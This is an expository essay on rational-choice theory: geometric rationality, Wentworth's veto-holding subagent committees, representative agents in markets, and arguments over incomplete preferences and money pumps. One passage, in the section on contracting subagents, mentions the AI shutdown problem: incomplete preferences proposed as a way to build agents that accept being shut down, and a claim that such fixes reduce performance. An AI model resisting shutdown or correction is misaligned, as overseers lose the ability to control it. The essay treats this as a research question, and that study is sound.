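We can see why this maximizes the weighted product by taking its logarithm, which is 75 ln u_A + 25 ln u_B up to a constant factor. Giving Ann more of the pears raises the logarithm at a rate of 75 × 1/2.25, and giving Ben more raises it at a rate of 25 × 2/1.5. Both rates are 33.33, so moving pears between them gains nothing, and this common rate is the price of the pears. For the apples, the rate is 66.67 for Ann but only 16.67 for Ben, so Ann should get all of them.

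Each buyer also spends exactly her budget at these prices. Ann spends 75/2.25 times her utility of 2.25, which is 75. This step works whenever doubling a bundle doubles its utility, and Eisenberg extended the theorem to all such utilities, as *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) explains.

The coin toss also fits this market. The good for sale is the right to decide the bakery's future, divided into percentage points of probability. If Ann and Ben have equal budgets, each buys 50 points. If Ann has twice Ben's budget, she buys two thirds of the probability. But this works only if neither partner gains anything when the other decides. If selling leaves Ann with 0.1, she benefits from points she didn't buy, and the theorem no longer applies.

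A different market is also needed when buyers have fallbacks other than nothing. *Rational Convex Programs* uses one with flexible budgets, in which every buyer ends up with more than her fallback. In all these markets, the buyers' weights either stay fixed as they trade or adjust to their fallbacks, whereas Kelly bettors' weights rise or fall according to how well they predict.

### Groups of groups

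*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, the December 2025 reconstruction of the theory, tries to build a geometrically rational agent from small pieces but runs into several problems. One is how to define the fallback, meaning what each party would get without an agreement, when there are more than two parties. If Ann won't cooperate, Ben might still cooperate with a third partner, so the fallback depends on which factions form. The post assumes for simplicity that if anyone refuses, everyone acts alone.

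Another problem is what the smallest parts should be. Garrabrant's are expected-utility maximizers, and the post explores simpler ones, such as parts that just count a quantity in the world. A single part that always pushes a quantity up can't keep a body at 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit. Two can, if one scores the temperature T and the other scores 197.2 − T, because the product of the scores peaks at 98.6. But above 197.2 degrees the second score is negative and the bargain fails. According to the post, this is acceptable for a human body but not for a general theory.

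The post also finds that groups can't combine in the way their members do. Suppose Ann and Ben's bakery is considering two possible joint projects with a dairy run by two partners. We measure each person's utility from what they would get alone, and each now gets 1 from their partnership. One project would give everyone 2. The other would give the bakers 3 each and the dairy partners about 1.41 each.

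If the four bargain as individuals, the second project wins, with a product of 18 against 16. If the two businesses bargain, each multiplies its members' utilities and then subtracts the 1 it already has. The first project scores (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 and the second scores (9 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 8, so the first wins.

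## Wentworth's committee: a market that cannot be exploited and has no utility function

Garrabrant's groups rank every pair of lotteries but violate the independence axiom. John Wentworth instead gives up completeness, the requirement that an agent rank every pair of options. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argues that a system can be safe from money pumps without complete preferences, and that such a system acts like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto.

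Wentworth came to this through a puzzle about finance, which he describes in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The usual theorems seem to imply that if nobody can pump money out of a system, the system maximizes expected utility. Nobody can pump money out of an ideal financial market, so he looked for its utility function. He found that economists already had a term, "non-existence of a representative agent", for the finding that a market may have no utility function.

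### A committee orders pizza

Wentworth imagines an agent that likes a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms better than plain cheese, and likes one with both toppings best. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa, even if someone offers it a small bonus to switch.

The agent could be a committee of two. Pam cares only about getting pepperoni, and Max cares only about getting mushrooms. They accept a swap only if it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

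| Pizza | Pam's utility | Max's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Max vetoes any swap from mushroom to pepperoni, and Pam vetoes the reverse, so a trader who offers them both swaps for a penny each sells neither. More generally, every swap they accept raises the sum of their utilities. So no series of swaps can bring them back to a pizza they gave up, which a money pump would require.

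No utility function over pizzas fits this behavior. If pepperoni had the higher utility, the committee would trade mushroom for it, and if mushroom had the higher utility, the committee would make the opposite trade. If the two had equal utility, the committee would trade either one for the other plus an olive, but Max won't give up his mushrooms for an olive.

One can still assign numbers to the pizzas that agree with every preference the committee has. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, and swapping the numbers of pepperoni and mushroom would work just as well. Wentworth calls such a numbering a weak utility function. He thinks weak utility functions are misleading because they treat the missing preference between pepperoni and mushroom as something we haven't found out yet, when the committee actually prefers to keep whichever of the two it has.

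### Enough members for any preferences

The same construction works for any finite number of options. Suppose an arrow runs from A to B whenever the agent would trade A for B, and the agent counts as preferring B to A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. If the arrows never form a cycle, some committee with a unanimity rule has exactly these preferences.

Such a committee has one member for each ranking of the options, from worst to best, that agrees with all the arrows. At least one such ranking exists, because we can build it by repeatedly choosing an option that no arrow points to, placing it next in the ranking, and crossing it out along with its arrows. If the agent prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher, so the swap from A to B passes.

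Now suppose the agent has no preference between A and B. We can add an arrow from A to B without creating a circle, because a circle would need a path from B back to A, which would mean the agent preferred A to B. So at least one member ranks B above A. By the same argument, another ranks A above B, and together they veto the swap in both directions.

This committee is usually much larger than necessary. The smallest sufficient number of members is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is 2 in the pizza example, since a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or be indifferent between them. With ten toppings, there would be 1,024 possible pizzas. If the agent preferred one pizza to another only when the first had all of the second's toppings and more, the order dimension would be 10.

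Less orderly preferences over 1,024 options can require up to 512 members. One reader of the post worried that a committee with preferences over all possible states of the world might need an absurd number of members. Another replied that human preferences are far from random. People care about a limited number of things, much as Pam and Max care about toppings.

### Preferences that depend on the past

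Wentworth also considers a traveler who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but the reverse if he has just come from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two options that look the same from outside. The traveler can't move directly from one to the other, so he never needs a preference between them. Wentworth uses the term "hidden state" for whatever part of the past affects later choices. The committee theorem applies again once each option includes this hidden state.

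Allowing hidden state makes the theorem more general but also makes its conditions easier to satisfy. Suppose a man pays three cents to go once around a circle of trades, notices, and refuses to do it again. Wentworth accepts that a committee can represent him, because his memory of the first round is part of his state. But then a committee can also represent a man who notices only after the hundredth round. If we count the whole past as part of the state, no state ever recurs, and the theorem rules out nothing. The theorem is informative only when we know in advance what the hidden state is, as we do in a market, where it is the division of wealth among the traders.

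### Apples and pears

Clara spends three quarters of her wealth on apples and the rest on pears, and David does the opposite. Each fruit costs $1, and Clara and David have $200 between them.

| Clara's wealth | David's wealth | Apples they buy | Pears they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $50 | 112.5 + 12.5 = 125 | 37.5 + 37.5 = 75 |
| $50 | $150 | 37.5 + 37.5 = 75 | 12.5 + 112.5 = 125 |

Prices and total wealth are the same in both rows, but the purchases differ. A single buyer who was indifferent between the two baskets might also buy this way, but indifference cannot explain the purchases after a small change in prices. Suppose apples cost 90 cents and pears $1.10 when David is richer. The pair then buys about 83 apples and 114 pears, although 125 apples and 75 pears would cost only $195. When Clara is richer and both fruits cost $1, the pair buys 125 apples and 75 pears, although the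 other basket would cost only $197. To make both purchases, a single buyer who always wanted more fruit would have to prefer each basket to the other.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar case in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice mostly wants peppers, Bob mostly wants mushrooms, and the market price is three peppers for a mushroom. Whether the market accepts a large offer of peppers for mushrooms depends on which of them owns nearly everything. Soares's arithmetic swaps their holdings, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. If Alice owned 20,000 mushrooms, she would sell half of them for 60,000 peppers, while Bob, with the same holdings, would want at least 90,000.

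Soares notes that his example relies on unequal starting wealth, and says he would be interested in a simple one that doesn't. Clara and David provide one if they start with $100 each, store their fruit, and trade with outsiders after every price change to restore their usual proportions. Pears stay at $1. When the price of apples is multiplied by f, Clara's wealth is multiplied by ¾f + ¼, and David's by ¼f + ¾.

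If apples go from $1 to $2, then to $4 and back to $1, Clara's wealth is multiplied by 1.75, 1.75 and 0.4375. She ends up with $134, and David with $127. If apples go from $1 to $4, then to $2 and back to $1, Clara ends up with $127 and David with $134. The final prices and total wealth are the same, but Clara and David together hold more apples than pears in the first case and more pears than apples in the second. Neither would give the other $7 to switch between these divisions of wealth, so the market has no preference between the two.

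If apples were shares that paid out on heads and pears were shares that paid out on tails, Clara and David would be Kelly bettors who assign heads probabilities of 75% and 25%. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), also by Wentworth, notes that a market of Kelly bettors does act like a single expected-utility maximizer. In the betting market, a shift of wealth from David to Clara amounts to an increase in the market's probability of heads. In the fruit market, where there is no uncertain event to bet on, the same shift only gives Clara's tastes more weight.

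### What economists know about representative agents

Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace the basic result to Antonelli in 1886. A group's demand depends only on its total wealth, however that wealth is divided, if everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way, whether rich or poor. At prices p, person i with wealth yᵢ must have a demand of the form

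aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ,

where b is the same for everyone. Adding these up gives a total that depends on the sum of the yᵢ alone. Clara would spend 75 cents of an extra dollar on apples and David 25 cents, so they fail the condition. Real households do too, according to Chiappori and Ekeland, who cite strong evidence from spending data. The economist W. M. Gorman later worked out which preferences meet it.

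Fixed shares of wealth can also produce a representative agent. If Clara always owns three quarters of the total, the pair spends 62.5% of its wealth on apples at any prices. A single buyer with the utility function 0.625 ln a + 0.375 ln b, for a apples and b pears, would do the same. (This is a case of Eisenberg's theorem about combining traders' utilities by multiplication.) If David always owns three quarters, the two coefficients swap. So this market has a utility function for any fixed division of wealth, but no single utility function still applies when the division changes.

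*Lecture 0*, a set of Oxford slides, gives a similar warning about complete markets, in which people can insure themselves against anything. One can always construct a representative agent for such a market, but the distribution of wealth may still affect what the market does.

In 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein asked what we can say about a market if we know only that each trader maximizes a utility function. The market's excess demand is what the traders want at given prices minus what they already own. It must vary continuously with prices and depend only on their ratios, and the goods the traders want to buy must be worth as much as those they want to sell. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved the following year that nothing else follows. Over any bounded range of prices that stays away from zero, any excess demand with these properties is that of some market with no more traders than goods. A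 market can therefore respond to prices in ways that no single utility maximizer would.

If the traders start with fixed amounts of money instead of goods, the problem is much harder. Chiappori and Ekeland solved it in 1997, but only for prices close to some starting point.

The behavior of small groups reveals more about their members. Chiappori and Ekeland describe a test based on a symmetry that holds for any single utility maximizer. If we compensate a buyer for price changes, a small rise in the price of apples affects her demand for pears exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of pears affects her demand for apples. In household data, people living alone pass this test, but families of two or more fail it. Couples' purchases fit a model in which two people make Pareto optimal decisions and prices and income shift the balance of power between them.

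Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, have the title closest to Wentworth's phrase but ask a narrower question. Let V(x, a) be a family of utility functions, where x is what a person gets and a is some trait, such as patience or aversion to risk. They look for a representative with trait ā for whom

λ₁V(x₁, a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ, aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, ā),

where the weights λᵢ add up to 1. This holds for every allocation only if utility rises in a straight line with x, which economists almost never assume. But the theorem requires the representative's utility function to come from the same family as everyone else's, so a function of some other kind might still fit the market's choices.

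In 2022, two readers of Wentworth's post searched the economics literature for a general proof that markets have no utility function. They found Jackson and Yariv's paper, judged it too restricted, and reported that a bounty had produced nothing better. One of them later concluded that economists use the term "representative agent" mainly when asking a different question, whether a group resembles its typical member.

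They were right about the paper, and no theorem could show that every market lacks a utility function, because some have one. But Wentworth claims only that markets don't always have one, which a single counterexample proves. Clara and David provide a counterexample, and Mantel and Debreu's theorem allows any number of others. The missing piece is a theorem stating when a market that nobody can exploit must have a utility function.

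Soares objects that Wentworth looks at the wrong outcomes. A market might value apples for Clara differently from apples for David, and if outcomes specify who owns what, the state is no longer hidden. The market would still leave many outcomes unranked, because Clara and David each veto any change that makes them worse off. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth retracted his original claim after accepting a further argument from Soares that the members would make agreements to fill these gaps.

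### Vetoes, and choices without a status quo

Other readers questioned the committee itself. One pointed out that its resistance to exploitation comes mostly from the unanimity rule and very little from the subagents. Suppose Pam and Max are joined by Olga, who likes olives, and the three decide by majority. Pam's order is pepperoni, mushroom, olive. Max's is mushroom, olive, pepperoni, and Olga's is olive, pepperoni, mushroom. Two of the three prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two prefer mushroom to olive, and two prefer olive to pepperoni, so anyone can drain their money by charging them for trades around this cycle.

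Wentworth agreed, but replied that a market works like a unanimous committee even though it doesn't look like one, because each trader can refuse to part with her own goods and has no interest in anyone else's. He expects the parts of a human mind to have similar vetoes over decisions that directly affect what they care about, and thinks this fits how people react when asked to trade one sacred value for another. The veto account fits less well when someone eats a third slice against her better judgment, because one part of her seems to have overruled another.

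It is also unclear what the committee does when it has no pizza and someone offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom. Neither member would veto either one. If the committee takes the pepperoni, even though it would have refused to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, then its decision depends on what counts as already having a pizza. The reader who raised this problem asked how close the mushroom pizza has to get before the committee counts as having it.

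Wentworth answered that the preferences leave such choices to the system's internal workings, and that in a market the choice usually cannot be seen from outside. If somebody offers $5,000 for five Apple shares, the buyer sees the same trade whichever owners supply the shares and however they divide the money. A rule that everyone trades at the same price narrows the possibilities further.

This seems a good answer for markets but a poor one for pizza, where anyone can see which topping the committee chose. The model also doesn't help the job-seeker who can't rank the hospital and the orchestra if she has not yet accepted either job, because it only describes when to keep what one already has.

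Another worry was that psychologists who describe the mind as made of parts are claiming more than that some of its preferences are missing. A system can behave like a committee without containing one, and different committees can produce the same behavior. Wentworth conjectures that evolution would rarely produce this behavior without actual subagents. If a brain consists of subagents with vetoes, a mutation that alters one of them still leaves a system without circular preferences. If it only behaves as though it did, most mutations would introduce circular preferences.

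### Adding uncertainty

The theorem covers only choices between outcomes that are certain. When there is risk, the members' rankings of outcomes are no longer enough to determine their choices. Suppose Pam and Max have a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to replace it with a gamble that has a 90% chance of both toppings and a 10% chance of plain cheese. Max's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.9, so he vetoes the gamble.

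Now suppose each of them assigns a utility of 0.8 instead of 1 to a pizza with only their favorite topping, and 0.1 instead of 0 to one with only the other topping. They would still make the same decisions about any pizza they were sure to get. But the gamble now raises Max's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.9 and Pam's from 0.1 to 0.9, so they accept it.

Wentworth conjectured that any system nobody can exploit under uncertainty is equivalent to a committee of expected-utility maximizers, each with its own beliefs. "Some Existing Selection Theorems" notes that he had proved only the version without probabilities, and *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) still lists uncertainty among the things to add.

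Economists had already proved a similar result. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show that, under a mild condition on the set of prizes, preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms except completeness can be represented by some set of utility functions. The representation is a unanimity rule, in which the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

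Their theorem falls short of the conjecture because it assumes the independence axiom, whereas Wentworth would like to derive the agent's structure from the fact that it cannot be exploited. The theorem also includes no hidden state and uses the same probabilities for all the utility functions.

A unanimity rule alone cannot protect a committee whose members disagree about the facts. Suppose Pam thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads and Max thinks it has a 90% chance of landing tails. A bookie can make a Dutch book against the pair by selling each of them a $1 ticket on the side they favor for 80 cents, and neither member vetoes either sale. The two would be safe if they first bet with each other until they agreed on a price, as traders in a market do.

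### Financial markets or logical induction?

"Why Subagents?" bases its argument on financial markets and the money pump, and doesn't mention logical induction. Wentworth connected markets to logical induction elsewhere in 2019, when he proved that every logical inductor's prices could come from a market that includes all the efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues had already shown this for one logical inductor, which they built from such traders.

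The proof adds one trader that always takes the other side of everyone else's combined orders. Once the other traders have budgets, their possible gains are limited because nobody can exploit the prices. The extra trader's possible losses are therefore limited too, so with a large enough budget it never has to stop trading.

Wentworth sees both results as reasons to replace utility functions with markets in many models. But each member of his committee needs its own utility function to decide what to veto, and the traders in a logical inductor have none.

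## Whether subagents would contract their way back to a utility function

Wentworth's committee is safe from money pumps because any member can veto a trade. But a member might give up a veto in return for something better. In *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell in 2023, Wentworth concedes that such deals undo the main claim of his earlier post. The argument, which comes from Nate Soares, is that members who can sign contracts can all do better by their own standards, so they have a reason to keep signing until the committee acts like a single agent with a utility function.

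Wentworth and Lorell wrote up the argument because Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI agents that accept being shut down. However, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that solutions to that problem have greatly reduced performance.

### Trading vetoes

Joan and Leo (the two authors in the original) share a pizza. Sometimes someone offers to trade it for a different one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

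| Pizza | Joan's utility | Leo's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Joan vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Leo vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If we read each refusal to trade in either direction as indifference, no utility function fits the pair's choices. All three toppings would need the same utility, yet the pair always swaps mushroom for pepperoni.

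Joan could agree to stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy if Leo stops vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could then get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they get many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy, Leo mostly loses anchovy pizzas.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When the two subagents sign the contract, they draw random numbers that decide whether each gives up its veto. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

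The post gives no frequencies, so suppose the pair starts with cheese and gets three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. These are the chances of ending up with each pizza:

| Pizza | No contract | Only Joan gives way | Both give way | Randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 22.4% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
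| Anchovy | 16.8% | 22.4% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Under the randomized contract, Joan always gives way and Leo gives way with probability q. The chance of anchovy is then 22.4% − 7.2% × q, which equals the original 16.8% when q is 7/9. At that value, the only change from the original is that 4.8 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to pepperoni.

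Both gain from this whatever their exact utilities, as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both always give way, whether they both gain depends on those utilities. With the utilities above, Leo would still gain, but if pepperoni were worth only 1.2 to him instead of 2, he would do better without any contract.

### Three steps to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option C. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The job-seeker's preferences are strongly incomplete too, where A is the hospital's lower offer, B is its higher offer and C is the orchestra.

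Pam and Max's preferences over the four pizzas aren't strongly incomplete. Their only unranked pair is mushroom and pepperoni, and both rank above cheese and below the pizza with both toppings. A utility function that gives mushroom and pepperoni the same value fits the committee's trades, provided the committee keeps what it has in a tie. If the menu also includes a mushroom pizza with an olive, and both members like olives, their preferences become strongly incomplete.

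The first of the argument's three steps is to show that a randomized contract can improve on any strongly incomplete preferences. Adding a preference for C over A makes C more common, and adding a preference for B over C makes it less common. If adding both for certain would change how often C comes up, adding one of them with a lower probability brings C back to its original frequency. The net effect is a shift from A to B.

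Next, Wentworth and Lorell show that if preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function fits them. Suppose an agent can't rank X against Y, or Y against Z. Then it can't rank X against Z either, since otherwise X, Y and Z would make its preferences strongly incomplete. So the options fall into groups within which the agent has no preferences. For any two groups, it prefers every option in one to every option in the other. We can therefore number the groups in order of preference and use the numbers as utilities.

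Together, these results imply that any arrangement no contract can improve has a utility function, because the members can all gain from a further contract as long as the preferences are strongly incomplete. The argument only needs some better contract to exist. The randomized contract may still leave room for improvement, as Wentworth explained to a reader who had found a case where it seemed to miss a gain.

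Joan and Leo reach a utility function with a single contract. With probability 7/9 they rank pepperoni above anchovy, and otherwise they rank the two equally. In both cases they rank sausage first, mushroom fourth and cheese last.

This ranking covers pizzas but not lotteries, so it doesn't show that the pair maximizes expected utility. A reader suspected that the contracts that restore completeness might violate the independence axiom, as Garrabrant's groups do, and Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it. I think it depends on how the members choose among contracts. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities satisfies independence, but Nash bargaining may not.

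### A market that insures itself

Wentworth and Lorell offer economists an alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Wentworth's earlier model let traders exchange goods but not sign contracts about the future. Without such contracts, a market's purchases can depend on its past, as with the fruit buyers Clara and David. After one series of apple prices, Clara had $134 and David $127, and after another the amounts were reversed, which changed what the market bought.

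Suppose both series are equally likely and both buyers dislike risk. They could agree in advance that whoever ends up richer will pay the other about $3.50. Each would then have about $130 in either case, and together they would hold equal amounts of apples and pears. The past would no longer affect what the market buys.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a real market has no representative agent, its members are missing a contract that would benefit them all, and somebody could earn a fee by arranging it. They challenge economists who deny that markets have representative agents to explain why they haven't gotten rich this way.

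Subagents might fail to agree on a contract because contracts are hard to write or because the parties keep secrets. On secrets, a reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which says roughly that when a buyer and a seller each privately know how much they value a good, no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Leo might exaggerate how much he loves anchovy to get better terms, and Joan might then refuse a deal that would have helped them both.

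### What could prevent the deal

Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as a sketch and list several gaps in it. The most important is that Joan and Leo think about the future when they sign a contract but treat every trade offer as if it were the last. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, a more far-sighted pair might want a mushroom pizza just to trade it away.

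Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing the utility of each pizza with the value of holding it at a given moment, including what it might be traded for later. These values change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They also think the odd mix of foresight and short-sightedness is sometimes realistic, for example when evolution or a designer shapes an agent that then acts without looking ahead.

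Joan and Leo must also agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could then bet on the offers, as Critch's owners bet on the colour of a cake. Even if they do agree, they may fail to settle on which of several good contracts to sign.

One reader objected that the argument works only for reversible choices. Suppose two people each prefer freedom to prison and prison to death, and neither would die to save the other. One is in prison and the other is dead. In theory, both would gain in expectation from a contract to swap places and later swap back, with the prisoner now free, but nobody can carry out the first swap.

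Wentworth accepted a weaker version of this. If a trade has no chance of happening, adding a preference for it changes nothing, so the group is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them as they are. An outsider could still describe the group's trades with a utility function, but the group would have no reason to adopt one.

The job-seeker is in the same position if the orchestra will permanently fill her place as soon as she turns it down. The reader pointed out that many choices between options that are hard to compare, such as how to live or what kind of society to build, are also hard to reverse. Incomplete preferences may do people little harm in such choices.

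### Looking ahead instead of signing

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) had already argued against the idea that only utility maximizers avoid foreseeable losses. Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited for this idea and found none showing that every agent who isn't an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Dominated plans don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance.

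He also defended the job-seeker's way out of the money pump, which is never to accept something worse than an option she has turned down. That policy considers only past options, so it doesn't help when the better option comes later. Suppose Joan and Leo have a mushroom pizza. Someone will offer them anchovy for it and then, if they accept, pepperoni for the anchovy. Joan vetoes the first trade, so they keep the mushroom pizza when they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Thornley calls this a single-sweetening money pump, because a sweetened version of what they started with is available at the end.

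In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he blamed the loss on the short-sighted veto and proposed the Caprice rule, named after a similar rule by Brian Weatherson for choosing with several probability functions. Under this rule, the agent considers every available sequence of trades. It rules out a sequence if another one has a result at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one, then picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

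| Plan | Result | Joan's utility | Leo's utility | Under the Caprice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first trade | Mushroom | 2 | 1 | Ruled out by pepperoni |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | Anchovy | 1 | 3 | Allowed |
| Accept both | Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | Allowed |

An agent that follows this rule never ends up with mushroom here, so there is no mushroom outcome for a contract to replace with pepperoni. The agent still has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two toppings.

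Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. If an agent looks ahead, it can use the Caprice rule. If it doesn't look ahead, it never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. On his view, the contract argument applies only when a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

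Even then the designer may not be able to help. Suppose an agent can't rank A against B and must pick one. Half the time B would have led to a better version of A, and the other half A would have led to a better version of B. Whichever it picks, it misses something better half the time. If the first case instead has a 60% chance, committing the agent to B lowers its error rate to 40%, but lowering it further requires predicting which case will occur.

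I think the Caprice rule suits a single agent much better than a committee. If the arbitrary choice is anchovy, Joan drops from 2 to 1. She would allow the first trade only if Leo promised not to veto the second, and that promise is a contract. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore stronger for subagents that hold vetoes, like the traders in a market, than for one person who judges pizzas by two standards.

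### When nobody knows what comes next

Wentworth replied that an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. When someone offers Joan and Leo anchovy, they usually don't know whether they will later be able to swap it for pepperoni.

Thornley extended the rule to cover this by letting the agent compare lotteries. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and the agent plans to accept it. For Joan, taking the anchovy then has an expected utility of 2, the same as keeping the mushroom. For Leo, it has an expected utility of 2.5, compared with 1 for the mushroom, so the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. If the chance is only 40%, the expected utility of taking the anchovy falls to 1.8 for Joan, so the rule allows the agent to keep the mushroom. The agent doesn't choose a dominated plan in either case.

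Wentworth was also suspicious of examples with only two or three choices, because they implicitly give every other trade a probability of zero. He noticed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is at best indifferent to completing its preferences and never actively wants to keep them incomplete. Thornley agreed that this was a problem and said he was still looking for a way around it.

### Does a lost option still count?

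Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness with a more elaborate money pump. Gustafsson grants that the usual pump doesn't force anybody to lose money, since the victim could rationally turn down the second trade, so he uses two principles to construct one that does. The first is that a choice should depend only on the options still available. The second is a rule of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might lead it to something worse and can't lead it to anything it prefers.

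Suppose the job-seeker has an offer of €62,000 from the hospital and faces four choices in a row. She can't rank any of the hospital's salaries against any of the orchestra's.

1. Settle for €61,000 at the hospital, or go on.
2. Settle for €60,000 at the hospital, or go on.
3. Take €50,000 at the orchestra, or go on.
4. Keep the original €62,000 at the hospital, or take €49,000 at the orchestra.

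She reasons backwards from the fourth choice, where she might take either job. If she goes on at the third, she therefore risks getting €49,000 at the orchestra and can't get anything she prefers to €50,000 there. Precaution therefore requires her to take the €50,000. That makes the second choice one between €60,000 at the hospital and €50,000 at the orchestra, and she might again take either. So if she goes on at the first, she risks getting €60,000 and can't get anything she prefers to €61,000. She settles for €61,000, although she could have kept €62,000 by going on three times.

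Under the Caprice rule, she could plan to go on three times and keep her job. She wouldn't take the €49,000 at the end, because she has already turned down €50,000 from the same orchestra. Gustafsson would object that the €50,000 is gone by then and should no longer influence her.

Machina's example of the mother and the second coin toss raised the same question, as did Garrabrant's example of the couple and the job that fell through. If rational people may take lost options into account, Gustafsson's trap doesn't work. I find it hard to see why someone who planned the whole path in advance should have to disregard the plan halfway through.

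### A rule with theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turned this kind of reply into a formal theory. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under this rule, the agent discards every option it ranks below another. Then it discards any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

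Bradley showed that the rule always leaves at least one option to choose exactly when the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition, which is weaker than transitivity, means that if the agent ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next, it never strictly prefers the last to the first.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies the rule to whole plans. Among the plans that pass the test now, the agent also rejects any that was a worse choice than another of them at an earlier point. If the job-seeker has given up the hospital's higher offer for the orchestra, and the hospital then repeats its lower offer, both jobs pass the test now. But at the start, the hospital's higher offer ruled out the lower one and not the orchestra, so she stays with the orchestra.

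Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have followed. The result covers uncertain events as well as certain ones, and three different ways of making a series of choices:

- An agent may pick its favourite plan afresh at every step. For uncertain events, this version of the theorem requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
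- An agent may predict its own later choices and work backwards from them. Strong Maximality without the memory isn't enough here, but Dynamic Strong Maximality is, even without that restriction on probabilities.
- An agent may pick a plan at the start and stick to it whatever happens, which makes the result immediate.

These theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves imply a dominated plan. They assume the agent has one precise set of probabilities, so they don't cover committees whose members disagree about the facts.

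### How much of the gap closes

An agent that remembers its past choices might still end up with complete preferences in practice, because each choice restricts the later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knows all the choices it might face, because every plan it could acceptably follow later was already acceptable at the start. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay.

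Trammelling can happen when an agent is offered a new option it didn't expect. If the job-seeker chose the orchestra over the hospital's higher offer without knowing that a lower one would follow, she will now reliably refuse the lower offer, although she can't rank it against the orchestra.

Petersen proves limits on this. No trammelling occurs if the choices ahead differ from what the agent expected but lead to the same outcomes. New outcomes may also appear. If they fall into classes where the agent can rank any two from the same class but no two from different classes, its choice between the classes' best outcomes always stays open. The job-seeker may come to reject many badly paid jobs, but however many offers she gets, her past never determines whether she takes the best hospital job or the best orchestra job.

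The proof covers only situations without chance events. It also doesn't apply to all five of Joan and Leo's pizzas, because they can rank cheese against both mushroom and anchovy but can't rank mushroom against anchovy. It does apply if the only options are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, and the choice between pepperoni and anchovy then stays open.

### Complete from the start?

Wentworth replied a couple of months later that Petersen had defined trammelling wrongly. An agent that picks one plan at the start and follows it behaves from then on as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. So the rule prevents preferences from being completed gradually only by completing them all at once.

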